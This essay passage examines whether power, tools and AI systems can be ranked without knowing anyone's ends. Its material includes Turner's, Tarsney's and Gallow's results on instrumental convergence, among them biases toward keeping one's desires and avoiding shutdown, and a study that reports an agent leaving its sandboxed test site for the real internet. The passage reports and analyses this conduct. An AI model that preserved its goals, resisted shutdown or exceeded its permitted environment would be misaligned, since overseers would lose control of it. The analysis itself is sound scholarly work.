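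Both findings bear on Baldwin's argument. The data on soldiers, steel and energy did help predict who would win, so these resources are relevant even before anyone specifies the dispute. But the standard ratio weights them equally, which wasted most of the information in the data. Carroll and Kenkel got a better score by fitting it to the results of disputes, so how much each resource counts depends on the purpose they chose. Nobody should expect the same score to predict which countries win elections to United Nations posts.

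Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, suspected a different fault in the usual measures. Population and gross domestic product (GDP) are gross indicators, which count what a country has without subtracting what it must spend to keep itself going. He argued for net resources, meaning assets minus liabilities. Suppose one country has 500 million people who each produce 1,000 a year and need 900 of it to live, and another has 50 million who each produce 4,000 and need 2,000. The first country produces 500 billion, two and a half times the second's 200 billion, but after meeting these needs the first has 50 billion left and the second has 100 billion.

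Since historical figures for such costs are scarce, Beckley approximated net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. In the example, this puts the smaller country ahead by 60 per cent. He compared the measures on about two centuries of wars and disputes involving great powers, and found that net resources predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross resources. By his measure, China is weaker than its total output suggests. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) continued the argument about measurement the following year in *Correspondence*. Lind (2024) writes that scholars still disagree about how to define and measure power, and about how much of it a great power needs.

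Beckley's correction is sensible for predicting wars, but it brings back Heyne's problem about useful work, because someone has to decide which spending is a liability before subtracting it. The 900 that each person in the first country needs is a cost only if the resources are for use against other states. For a government that aims to feed its people, that spending is the purpose of the economy, and the first country does more because it keeps ten times as many people alive.

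A measure of resources can also predict winners better than chance overall but worse than chance for one kind of end. Suppose a measure picks the winner in 70 of 100 disputes, when tossing a coin would pick about 50. Half of the disputes are about territory and half are about changing another government's policy. The measure could be right in 48 of the 50 territorial disputes and only 22 of the 50 policy disputes, in which case the side with more resources usually lost the policy disputes. To learn whether a resource helps with different ends, we would need a separate success rate for each kind of end. Even if every rate were above chance, each would be an average, so the resource might not have helped in every dispute.

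Recorded disputes are also a poor sample of what power does. Guzzini notes that a politician who wins most battles may avoid the ones he expects to lose, and that other people may give in to a powerful actor before any conflict begins. If small states usually yield to a large one without a fight, the remaining disputes will tend to be those in which its size mattered least, and the data would understate how useful its resources are. The data would overstate their usefulness if large states picked only fights they were sure to win. A country that uses its wealth to befriend its neighbours may have no disputes to count.

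## What a ranking of means leaves undecided

Records of disputes can show how often a resource helped governments with the ends they happened to have, but not how far anyone could rank means without knowing the ends. Tarsney's two strict relations, inclusion and interiority, rarely apply to real choices, so he tries two looser ones, again for agents with random utilities. He then proves that no relation of this kind can rank every pair of means.

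### Letting outcomes swap places

Suppose a household chooses one of three films by drawing a ticket from a hat. In the first arrangement, film A has three tickets, B has two and C has one. In the second, B has three, A has two and C has one, and Ruth may turn one of A's tickets into a ticket for B before the draw. Neither arrangement offers everything that the other does. But if A and B swapped names in the first arrangement, its draw would be one of the two that Ruth can choose between in the second.

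Tarsney calls this relation permuted inclusion. A position gives at least as much power as another if, after some swap of outcomes, it offers every lottery that the other offers. The idea is that power should depend on how wide a range of outcomes an agent can influence, not on which outcomes they are. Turner's copy condition uses the same kind of swap.

By Proposition 3, an agent with random ends is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense as the one with less. The random draw treats all outcomes alike, so a position and its swapped copy are equally likely to be the better one, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But the two choices may be equally likely, as in Tarsney's counterexample, which has the same probabilities as the two film draws. Ruth wants the fixed draw if she prefers A to B, and the other arrangement if she prefers B to A, because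 the extra choice it gives her is only another way to favour B. She is therefore equally likely to choose either arrangement, although one gives her more power.

Permuted interiority is more demanding, because after the swap the larger position must include the smaller one with room to spare in every direction. Suppose Ruth can either accept a draw in which A has three of the five tickets and B and C have one each, or take charge. If she takes charge, she can have B for certain, C for certain, or a coin toss between A and B. Anyone whose favourite is B or C will take charge. Someone who cares only about A will accept the draw, since it gives a 3/5 chance of A and the coin toss gives only 1/2. At least two random agents in three therefore choose the position with more power.

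According to Proposition 4, permuted interiority always makes an agent with random ends more likely than not to choose the larger position. Some agents are exactly indifferent between the smaller position and its swapped copy. They prefer the larger position to both, because it offers something slightly better than anything in the copy. Agents with nearly the same utilities, who like the smaller position a little more than its copy, also prefer the larger one. Random agents would split evenly between the smaller position and its copy, so these agents bring the larger position's share above half.

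### A veto or two extra tickets

Now suppose each film has one ticket, and Ruth can have either a veto or a boost. A veto removes one film, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/2. A boost adds two tickets for one film, which raises its probability to 3/5 and lowers each of the others to 1/5.

None of Tarsney's four relations ranks these two positions, because only a veto can rule a film out and only a boost can raise a film's chances above one half. Swapping the films' names doesn't change this, since Ruth can already use either power on any film.

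If she values two of the films at 1 and the third at 0, a veto is worth 1 to her and a boost 4/5. If she values only one film at 1 and the other two at 0, a veto is worth 1/2 and a boost 3/5. A person picked at random will therefore almost certainly want the veto if nearly everyone in the population is content with two of the films, and the boost if nearly everyone is content with only one. Both populations can be symmetric between the films, with each film equally likely to be the odd one out, and both can include a few people with every other pattern of preferences. They therefore meet Tarsney's conditions for random ends.

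This proves Proposition 5. A complete ranking would have to put the veto above the boost, below it or level with it. Ranking the veto higher gives the wrong prediction for the hard-to-please population, ranking the boost higher gives the wrong one for the easy-to-please population, and a tie is wrong for both. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power built without information about ends will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

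A numerical index doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney considers one that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give it, and averages the results. With three films there are eight such sets, including the empty set and the set of all three. The veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65, so the index ranks the veto higher, but people who want only one film would be right to ignore that ranking.

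Filling the gap in the ranking requires knowing only how much Ruth values her second-choice film relative to the other two. She doesn't have to say which film she likes best, or why. If she values her favourite film at 1, the worst at 0 and the remaining film at *x*, the veto is worth (1 + *x*)/2 to her and the boost (3 + *x*)/5, so the veto is better whenever *x* is more than 1/3.

Someone who knew nothing about Ruth would have to guess how *x* varies. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the veto is better with probability 2/3. If they come from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the probability is exactly 1/2. In both cases all three films have the same distribution, so the answer changes only because of how common middling films are compared with outstanding ones. The same question arises when a firm chooses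 between a sprinkler system, which prevents one terrible outcome, and a laboratory, which occasionally produces a brilliant one.

### Random desires and three biases

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he assumes more about the draw. It assigns a value to each "world", a complete way that things could turn out. Every world has the same expected value, its possible values lie symmetrically around that average, and learning the value of one world gives no information about the others.

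Under these assumptions, an agent is equally likely to prefer act A to act B or B to A, whatever the two acts are. This is because every agent that prefers A to B has a counterpart whose desires are reflected around the average, so that a world the first agent values at 3 above average is 3 below average for the counterpart. The counterpart prefers B to A, and the draw is equally likely to produce either agent.

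When there are three or more acts, some can still be best more often than others despite this even split within each pair. Gallow finds three such biases.

- Agents tend to choose acts that leave less to chance. He shows this for desires with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an act leads to one world for certain, its value varies as much as that world's value does. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, it averages their values, so it varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best one available.
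- In many simple decisions, agents tend to keep their present desires. An agent that keeps them can later choose between *a* and *b*, while one that changes them in a particular way is sure to choose *a*. Even if the agent also cares about the change itself, two of the three possible results require keeping its desires. If all three are equally likely to be best, it keeps them with probability 2/3.
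- Agents tend to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it and stop or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it should wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

The bias towards certainty is poor evidence about which means are better. Gallow points out that an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best one available, but also more likely to be the worst. Nobody would call a machine superior on that basis.

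Philosophers also dispute whether reason requires an agent to keep its desires. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, or choosing suitable means, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow claims only that random desires will more often favour keeping those desires.

The bias towards more choices sounds closest to the usual idea of power, but Gallow shows that it can favour risking death. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. That conclusion depends on treating "survived after three rounds" and "survived after four" as different outcomes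 with unrelated values. If the agent cares only whether it ends up alive or dead, it is equally likely to prefer either, so it is as likely to play as not.

All three biases may be small. In a comment on his draft, Gallow explained that a bias means only that an agent chooses an act with a probability above 1/*N* when there are *N* acts. He also proves a limit for single decisions in which every act leads to its own set of worlds. With three acts, each is best with a probability of at least 1/4, so no act can be best for more than half of all random agents, far fewer than "almost any end" implies.

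### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow applies the even split to contingency plans, which specify what an agent will do in every situation it might face. If the agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, any plan that involves gathering resources is as likely to be worse than a given alternative as better. He concludes that most of the goods on Bostrom's list are not convergent, because an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them.

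Readers challenged this step when Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online in June 2023. One of them imagined two plans of a million actions each. The first makes a million small changes to the world, while the second uses its first action to improve technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all the plans that turn out best could still begin by improving technology.

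The films show that this is possible. Ruth can use a veto in three ways and a boost in three ways. With uniform utilities, any particular veto is as likely as any particular boost to be the better of the two. She will still want the veto two times out of three, because she can wait to decide how to use it until she knows what she likes. An engineer wants to know whether a tool is good to have before deciding on a use for it, so the first step matters more here than a comparison of two complete plans.

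Gallow replied that more plans may begin with the step that increases power, but their results may be harder to predict, and that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The reader then proposed a case that involved no chance and had the same number of actions either way, and argued that the advantage would remain.

Whether it remains depends on how the agent's desires are related to one another. Suppose a traveller on a straight road must take ten steps of one mile each, left or right. On foot she can finish at any of eleven places, none more than ten miles away. If she instead uses her first step to fetch a bicycle that covers five miles a step, she can finish at any of ten other places, up to 45 miles away. If the value of each place is independent of all the others, as Gallow assumes, the best of these 21 places is slightly more likely to be within reach on foot, so the bicycle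 gives her no advantage even though it takes her much further.

But if she wants to finish as close as possible to a town, and the town is equally likely to be anywhere within 45 miles, the bicycle is better for about three quarters of the town's possible locations. Places near the town are nearly as good as the town itself, so a few well-spread places serve her better than many close together. One of the distributions in the reader's example already makes nearby outcomes similar in value. Other readers objected directly to Gallow's assumption of independence, because people and machines usually value similar worlds similarly.

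This objection seems right, and it helps the case for all-purpose means. Most tools are useful because a person who can get close to what she wants is usually better off than one who can't. However, the objection assumes that similar outcomes have similar values, which is a fairly modest assumption but still one about ends. Thorstad reads Gallow's work as showing "nothing from nothing", meaning that nobody can establish a troubling tendency to seek power without substantive assumptions about the agents concerned.

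### What counts as one outcome

The same difficulty affects Turner's example of a choice between one final state on the left and three on the right. Suppose the three on the right differ only in the colour of the walls, and the agent doesn't care about colour. It has only two outcomes to compare, each equally likely to be better, so the probability that right is better falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The answer depends on whether we treat the four states alike or the two kinds of state alike, and both approaches look impartial.

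Describing outcomes in more detail can also eliminate dominance. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which an outcome's description shows which act led to it. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome it likes for certain, or press a button that produces one at random. In the small world version, pressing the button is never better than every other act. In the grand world version, it can be, because the agent may enjoy surprises, which none of the certain acts provides. Gallow proves that in any grand world decision, every act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires. Inclusion then never holds between two acts, because each leads to outcomes that the other can't produce.

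Turner has studied how his results change with the way an agent's ends are described. He considers objectives that depend only on certain features of a state, because designers of real systems can't give a separate reward to each of a trillion states. In one of his examples, an agent can go left to two final states or right to three. Both states on the left contain a triangle, while those on the right contain a circle or a star. An agent that cares only about shapes therefore chooses between one shape on the left and two on the right. Going right is then best for at least two thirds of the ways of assigning values to the shapes, whereas counting states would suggest three fifths. Features can also weaken the tendency to favor the choice that leads to more states. If the agent's objective depends only on whether it is alive or dead, each outcome is equally likely to be best, however many states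 the agent could reach by staying alive.

For some features, the sign of the weight matters more than its size. Turner imagines training a system to play a strategy game and rewarding it for the resources it holds at the end, each with its own weight. The system learns to collect any resource with a positive weight, but if all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away. Exchanging the weights of gold and timber can't turn one kind of objective into the other, so Turner's method of swapping can't show which kind is more common. To settle that, one has to judge that people are unlikely to reward a system for having nothing, which is reasonable but is again a judgement about ends.

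He also compares ends that concern only what an agent observes with ends that also concern what it does. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to be shut down, and then presses one of two buttons. If it is still running, each button produces a different observation. If it has been shut down, the buttons do nothing. If we count only observations, there are two possible histories in which it keeps running and one in which it doesn't. If we also count button presses, there are two of each, and staying on no longer has an advantage. The devoted hand weaver has ends of the second kind, since he cares how people make cloth as well as how much they have.

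### Whether any distribution over ends is neutral

All this makes it hard to find a neutral distribution over ends. Treating outcomes alike is neutral only relative to a list of outcomes, and whoever writes the list decides which differences matter. The shape of the distribution matters too, as the choice between the veto and the boost shows. Tarsney avoids choosing a shape, so has to accept an incomplete ranking. Gallow gets a verdict on every pair of plans by assuming symmetry and independence. He defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of and asked critics to propose another.

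One critic answered that the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that training produces in AI systems. For tools that people use, the equivalent would be the distribution of ends that people actually have. A hardware shop relies on something like this when it decides which drills to stock. It only has to find out what its customers want, without choosing their ends for them. But the resulting ranking is a fact about those customers, and it may change if they start to want different things.

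A more cautious approach is to try many distributions and many descriptions of the outcomes and keep only the rankings that hold under all the reasonable ones, as Sen did with weights. The veto and the boost would remain unranked, but a test would still rank above a garbled version of the same test, as long as nobody cares about the testing itself.

### Why the ranking is firmest at the extreme

The main exception to this incompleteness is very great power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have any lottery that another position offers, so no agent in his model would do better in another position. This holds for people who are easy or hard to please, however common each kind is.

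Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when its options change slightly. Suppose Ruth can choose the film, but one time in twenty the household plays one of the other two by mistake, each equally often. If her utilities for the films are 1, *x* and 0, her expected utility is 0.95 + 0.025*x*. This arrangement is better for her than the boost for any *x*. It is also better than the veto unless *x* is above about 0.95, and then it is worse by at most 0.025. If her utilities are independent and uniform, she will prefer it to the veto about 95 per cent of the time.

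But near-absolute power doesn't rank above everything. If Ruth is equally happy with two of the films, a veto guarantees her a good evening, while choosing the film herself doesn't if she sometimes chooses by mistake. Tarsney allows for such cases, since he expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are large. He also doubts that absolute power is possible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, even if Ruth can choose any film, she can't choose to watch one that somebody else picked as a surprise.

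Few techniques give anyone near-absolute power over the world, but some come close within a narrow range of outcomes. A laser cutter can cut almost any flat shape from a sheet of steel, while a stamping press with twenty dies can produce only twenty shapes. For someone who needs one piece and cares only about its shape, the cutter is at least as good for nearly every shape. This result is much stronger than a count of most ends, and it doesn't require a list of who wants which shapes.

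The result weakens when the outcomes include more than shape. The press may stamp a thousand brackets in the time the cutter takes to make fifty, so only the press can deliver ten thousand by Friday. Neither machine then offers everything the other does, and which is better depends on what the buyer needs. But she can choose between them without deciding what the parts are for, if she knows roughly how many she will want and how often the design will change.

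## Whether AI systems can be ranked by general capability

A laser cutter has an advantage over a stamping press because it can make shapes that nobody had in mind when they bought it. Similarly, people often call one AI system more capable than another without specifying a use. *General capability* means a system's performance across many different tasks, treated as one quantity. Some theorists have tried to define it mathematically, and evaluators have tried to extract it from test scores.

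### Weighting goals by simplicity

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a chess game that pays 1 for a win. The rewards define the goal, so a chess game that pays for losing is a different environment. Nobody tells the agent the goal, and it has to learn from the rewards what pays. Their measure is

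Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 40.

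Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it excels in only one fairly complex environment and can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A crude program that remembers which action has produced the most reward after each observation ranks above it, even though Deep Blue is better at chess. Legg and Hutter considered this the right result for a measure of generality.

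The weights apply to ends as well as environments, because the program that describes an environment must also describe what it rewards. Universal intelligence is therefore an average over ends, like Turner's POWER, with weights that depend on description length. The weights don't depend on anyone's wishes, but a person whose goal takes a long program to describe has no reason to accept them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

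*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure intelligence by decisions in many environments but, with good reason, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing what to believe, and someone can follow it without thinking that success at simple tasks matters more than success at complicated ones.

### Making any agent look clever or dull

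The score also depends on the reference machine, since a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large.

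Whatever action an agent takes first, say "left", there is an environment that gives nothing forever to agents that start with that action and full reward forever to all others. Leike and Hutter call these two fates hell and heaven. Some reference machines give this environment a program so short that it carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. On such a machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

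This works even against AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that has the highest possible score on the original machine. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, a similar construction gives a machine on which its score is as close to the top as one likes.

Such a machine can greatly reduce the weight of ordinary environments while making them only slightly harder to describe. In the example, each environment needs only about ten extra bits, but the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so those bits divide its weight by about a thousand. A ten-bit difference is negligible for many purposes, and the theory of complexity relies on the fact that switching machines changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount.

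One could exclude these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a machine must be easy to translate into an approved machine, someone still has to choose the approved one. Leike and Hutter conclude from their proof that Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter co-created, is "entirely subjective".

They also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents would ever act differently, one environment can lead both to the first situation where they do, then forever reward only the action one of them takes. Another environment can reward only the other agent's action, so each agent does better than the other in some environment.

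This doesn't contradict the proofs about extra options and free information, which compare what a person could do with different means if she knew her ends and used each means well. An agent in Legg and Hutter's theory is a fixed way of behaving that must discover its ends as it goes, so there is always some environment that penalizes its first guess. Legg and Hutter considered agents that people could tell what to do, but thought that understanding language was too much to require of every agent. Today's language models do take instructions, which makes them more like tools whose owner picks the goal.

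### Why no search method is best for every problem

The problems on a finite list can all be weighted equally, but then no method ranks above another. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for search methods, which try one candidate after another to find a good one. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods do equally well after the same number of tries, not counting repeats, and neither does better than picking at random.

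Suppose a farm has three sites in a row for a well. Each site may be wet or dry, so there are eight possible farms. Ada and Ben can each dig two holes, and both start on the left. If that hole is dry, Ada moves to the far right and Ben moves to the middle. Each finds water on six of the eight farms. Ada succeeds and Ben fails if only the right-hand site is wet, and the reverse happens if only the middle site is wet. On the other six farms, they do equally well.

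But water often lies in continuous layers, so neighbouring sites tend to be alike. If we rule out the two farms where the middle site differs from both its neighbours, Ada finds water on five of the remaining six farms and Ben on four. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. Their main lesson is that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

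Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when all methods tie on a finite set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the results among the candidates must always produce another problem in the set. The layered farms fail the second condition, because moving the water from the right-hand site to the middle gives a farm that we ruled out. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

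Turner shuffled rewards between states in much the same way. His theorems favour one side because it offers more states, whereas Ada and Ben test the same number of sites. If Ada drilled a third hole, she would find water on seven farms out of eight, including every farm where she or Ben had succeeded with two. A driller who dug twice on the left would succeed on only four farms and would never do better than Ada or Ben. More search therefore dominates less, and repeating a hole is worse than drilling a new one, even though the no free lunch theorems don't determine the best order of search. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) likewise notes that a method that repeats itself can be systematically worse than random search.

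The same paper quotes Hutter, who called the theorems a myth with little practical importance and wrote that "we usually do not care about the maximum of white noise functions", meaning problems with no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems produce unusually simple data and that neural networks are likewise biased toward simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training.

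Wolpert is unconvinced by replies of this type because they assume a particular distribution of problems and then, unsurprisingly, show that some methods suit it better. Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed is also not enough to show which method they favour. He gives the example of the ordinary practice of testing several methods on unseen data and keeping the one that does best. Over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst works just as well. Nobody would do this, but he points out that nobody has managed to write down the assumption that makes it foolish. Every contest that ranks AI systems by hidden test questions relies on that assumption.

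He is right that a ranking needs some assumption about problems, but that assumption can be about the world rather than about ends. For example, the fact that water lies in layers would also help someone who wanted a dry site for a cellar, since she too should move to the far side after one wet hole. A system that has learned how the world works can therefore be better for many ends at once, although it would lose its advantage in a world without those patterns. Hutter's phrase about what we care about raises a separate issue, because a system can also score well by being good at what people usually ask for.

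### Measuring control without naming a goal

Another approach is to measure how much control an agent has and leave goals out altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 in *Empowerment*, because designers otherwise had to invent and adjust a new utility function for each case. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future situation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for a single step:

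𝓔(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *A* the action and *S*′ the next state. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S*′, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions. A robot in the middle of an empty grid can move in four directions and reach four different squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If a faulty motor moved it at random regardless of its choice, its empowerment would be zero, however many squares it visited.

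Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that empowerment requires an agent to have influence and be able to sense it. They also connect empowerment with preparedness, the idea that an agent with more control is readier for whatever it turns out to need. This idea is close to Tarsney's account of power, but empowerment has the same problem as Turner's counts of outcomes. A robot that can choose among nine colours for a wall has about 3.2 bits of empowerment, even if nobody cares about the colour.

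Belikov points out that empowerment belongs to a state, its surroundings and the available actions, and not to the agent's way of choosing. An expert and a beginner at the same controls have the same empowerment. To compare AI systems, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore use what they call effective empowerment:

𝓔(π) = average over states of *I*(*a*; *s*\* | *s*)

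In this formula, *a* is the action that the system actually takes, and *s*\* is the state a random number of steps later. The formula doesn't take a maximum, so a system that overlooks a useful button gets no credit for it. The states are texts such as web pages, and two texts can describe the same situation in different words. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to turn texts into short lists of numbers and to estimate the mutual information from those lists.

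Song and colleagues first tried the method on two puzzles where they could check its estimates by direct calculation. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes in it. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved disks of different sizes between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlations between the estimates and the direct calculations were between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered the average reward, and effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.

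They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was no clear relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures of variety in the agents' behaviour correlated with reward even more weakly, at 0.16 or below.

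Some of the failures came from control that was real but useless for the task. The model Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation Reddit site in 40 per cent of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment but did not help it complete its assignments. In a retail customer service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Their empowerment was higher than the largest model's, although all of them failed nearly every task.

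Even the measure of reward depended on a choice of ends, because Song and colleagues discounted rewards that came later. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 and its older GPT-4o completed 15 of 106. But o3 took more steps, so GPT-4o had the higher discounted reward, at 0.054 against 0.032. GPT-4o also had much higher empowerment, at 0.71 bits against 0.39. In this case empowerment agreed with the ranking for impatient users, though someone in no hurry could reasonably have preferred o3.

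Song and colleagues call empowerment a "goal-agnostic" measure, which is true of the calculation because it uses no rewards. But the theory linking empowerment to usefulness assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state and favours actions in proportion to how much reward they bring. Under these assumptions, the average reward across goals has a lower bound that rises with the square root of empowerment. A uniform spread of rewards treats all states alike, as Turner's and Tarsney's random draws do. The lower bound also can't show which of two systems gets more reward, because the system with the smaller bound may exceed it by a wide margin.

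The choice of goals also affects the data. If a system always took the same action in a given state, that action would carry no information, and effective empowerment would be zero even if the action were perfect. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving the systems many different goals, some written by a language model. An evaluator who used different goals could get different figures for the same system.

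The measure may be more useful for noticing when a system gains access to something. In a version of the shop's administration site where agents had to find a hidden password, GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimates averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and about −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. The estimate rose when the agent gained control of much more of the site, even though logging in earned no reward.

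### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

Most rankings of AI systems start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Simple averages would not work well, because few systems have taken every test and an easy test stops separating the best systems once they all score near 100 per cent. Epoch instead borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

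expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, or how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 0.1, a system whose capability is ten points above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and one twenty points above it about 88 per cent.

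Morris had to decide how many points a city or an army was worth. Epoch calculates its weights from the pattern of scores, so it doesn't have to decide how many points of mathematics equal a point of programming, but the ranking still depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Suppose one system is better at mathematics and another is better at law. If the collection has eight mathematics tests and two law tests, the best-fitting single number will mostly reflect mathematics, and the first system will rank higher. If the proportions were reversed, the order might be too. The formula also assumes a common scale by giving each system only one *C*, so it can't establish that such a scale exists.

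Researchers test whether AI systems have a single general capability by looking at how far scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one factor accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation among the language models they studied, and that three factors together accounted for about 97 per cent. The second and third factors mostly separated models strong in mathematics and programming from models with other strengths. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and thought that three abilities described the results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

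A large common factor is partly a result of comparing very unequal systems. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, running and arithmetic, the scores would rise together because older children do better at everything. Among ten-year-olds alone, the fastest runner might be a poor reader. A collection of language models that includes both tiny and enormous ones resembles the mixed-age group. The common factor then helps little with the choice most buyers face, between a few leading systems released at about the same time.

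Systems that are close together on the index can rank in the opposite order on a particular test. Suppose the system that ranks first overall correctly answers 55 per cent of a set of difficult academic questions, while the second-ranked system correctly answers 65 per cent. The first system doesn't dominate the second, and someone who wants help with questions like those has reason to choose the second.

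A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and aims a player has to work out by playing. A language model needs a harness to play them, which is software that passes information between the model and the game. Suppose a model solves six games in ten with a plain harness and nine in ten with one that also keeps notes on its earlier moves. Using the plain harness for every model gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the score with notes is a better guide for a customer who will also have that feature. A single score for the model does not show which harness was used.

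### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Some people rank systems by compute, the number of calculations used to train them, instead of by benchmarks. Compute has a physical unit, like White's energy, and measuring it requires no list of tasks. Within one family of models trained in the same way, more compute usually improves results on many tasks.

Training compute can rank models in the wrong order when they were trained by different methods. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch's own capability index. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training, where each extra calculation could bring a larger gain. A ranking by training compute would have put the two models in the wrong order for most users, much as ranking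 societies by fuel use would favour one that burned more because its houses were draughty.

Available compute is a better all-purpose means than compute that has already been used. The owner of a data centre can use it to train a new model, forecast the weather or design a bridge. Once she has used a year's computing on a chess program, the amount she used doesn't help someone who wants a weather forecast. Similarly, an extra hole is useful to the drillers whatever the ground is like, but two well-placed holes can be more useful than three badly placed ones.

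### Shared ability or shared choices

Benchmark scores could share a common factor because different tasks use the same abilities. Following instructions, keeping track of a long argument and noticing one's own mistakes all help with preparing a tax return, writing a proof and fixing a bug. If this is the main reason, a higher score is evidence that a system will also do better at untested tasks, including those that serve goals the testers don't share.

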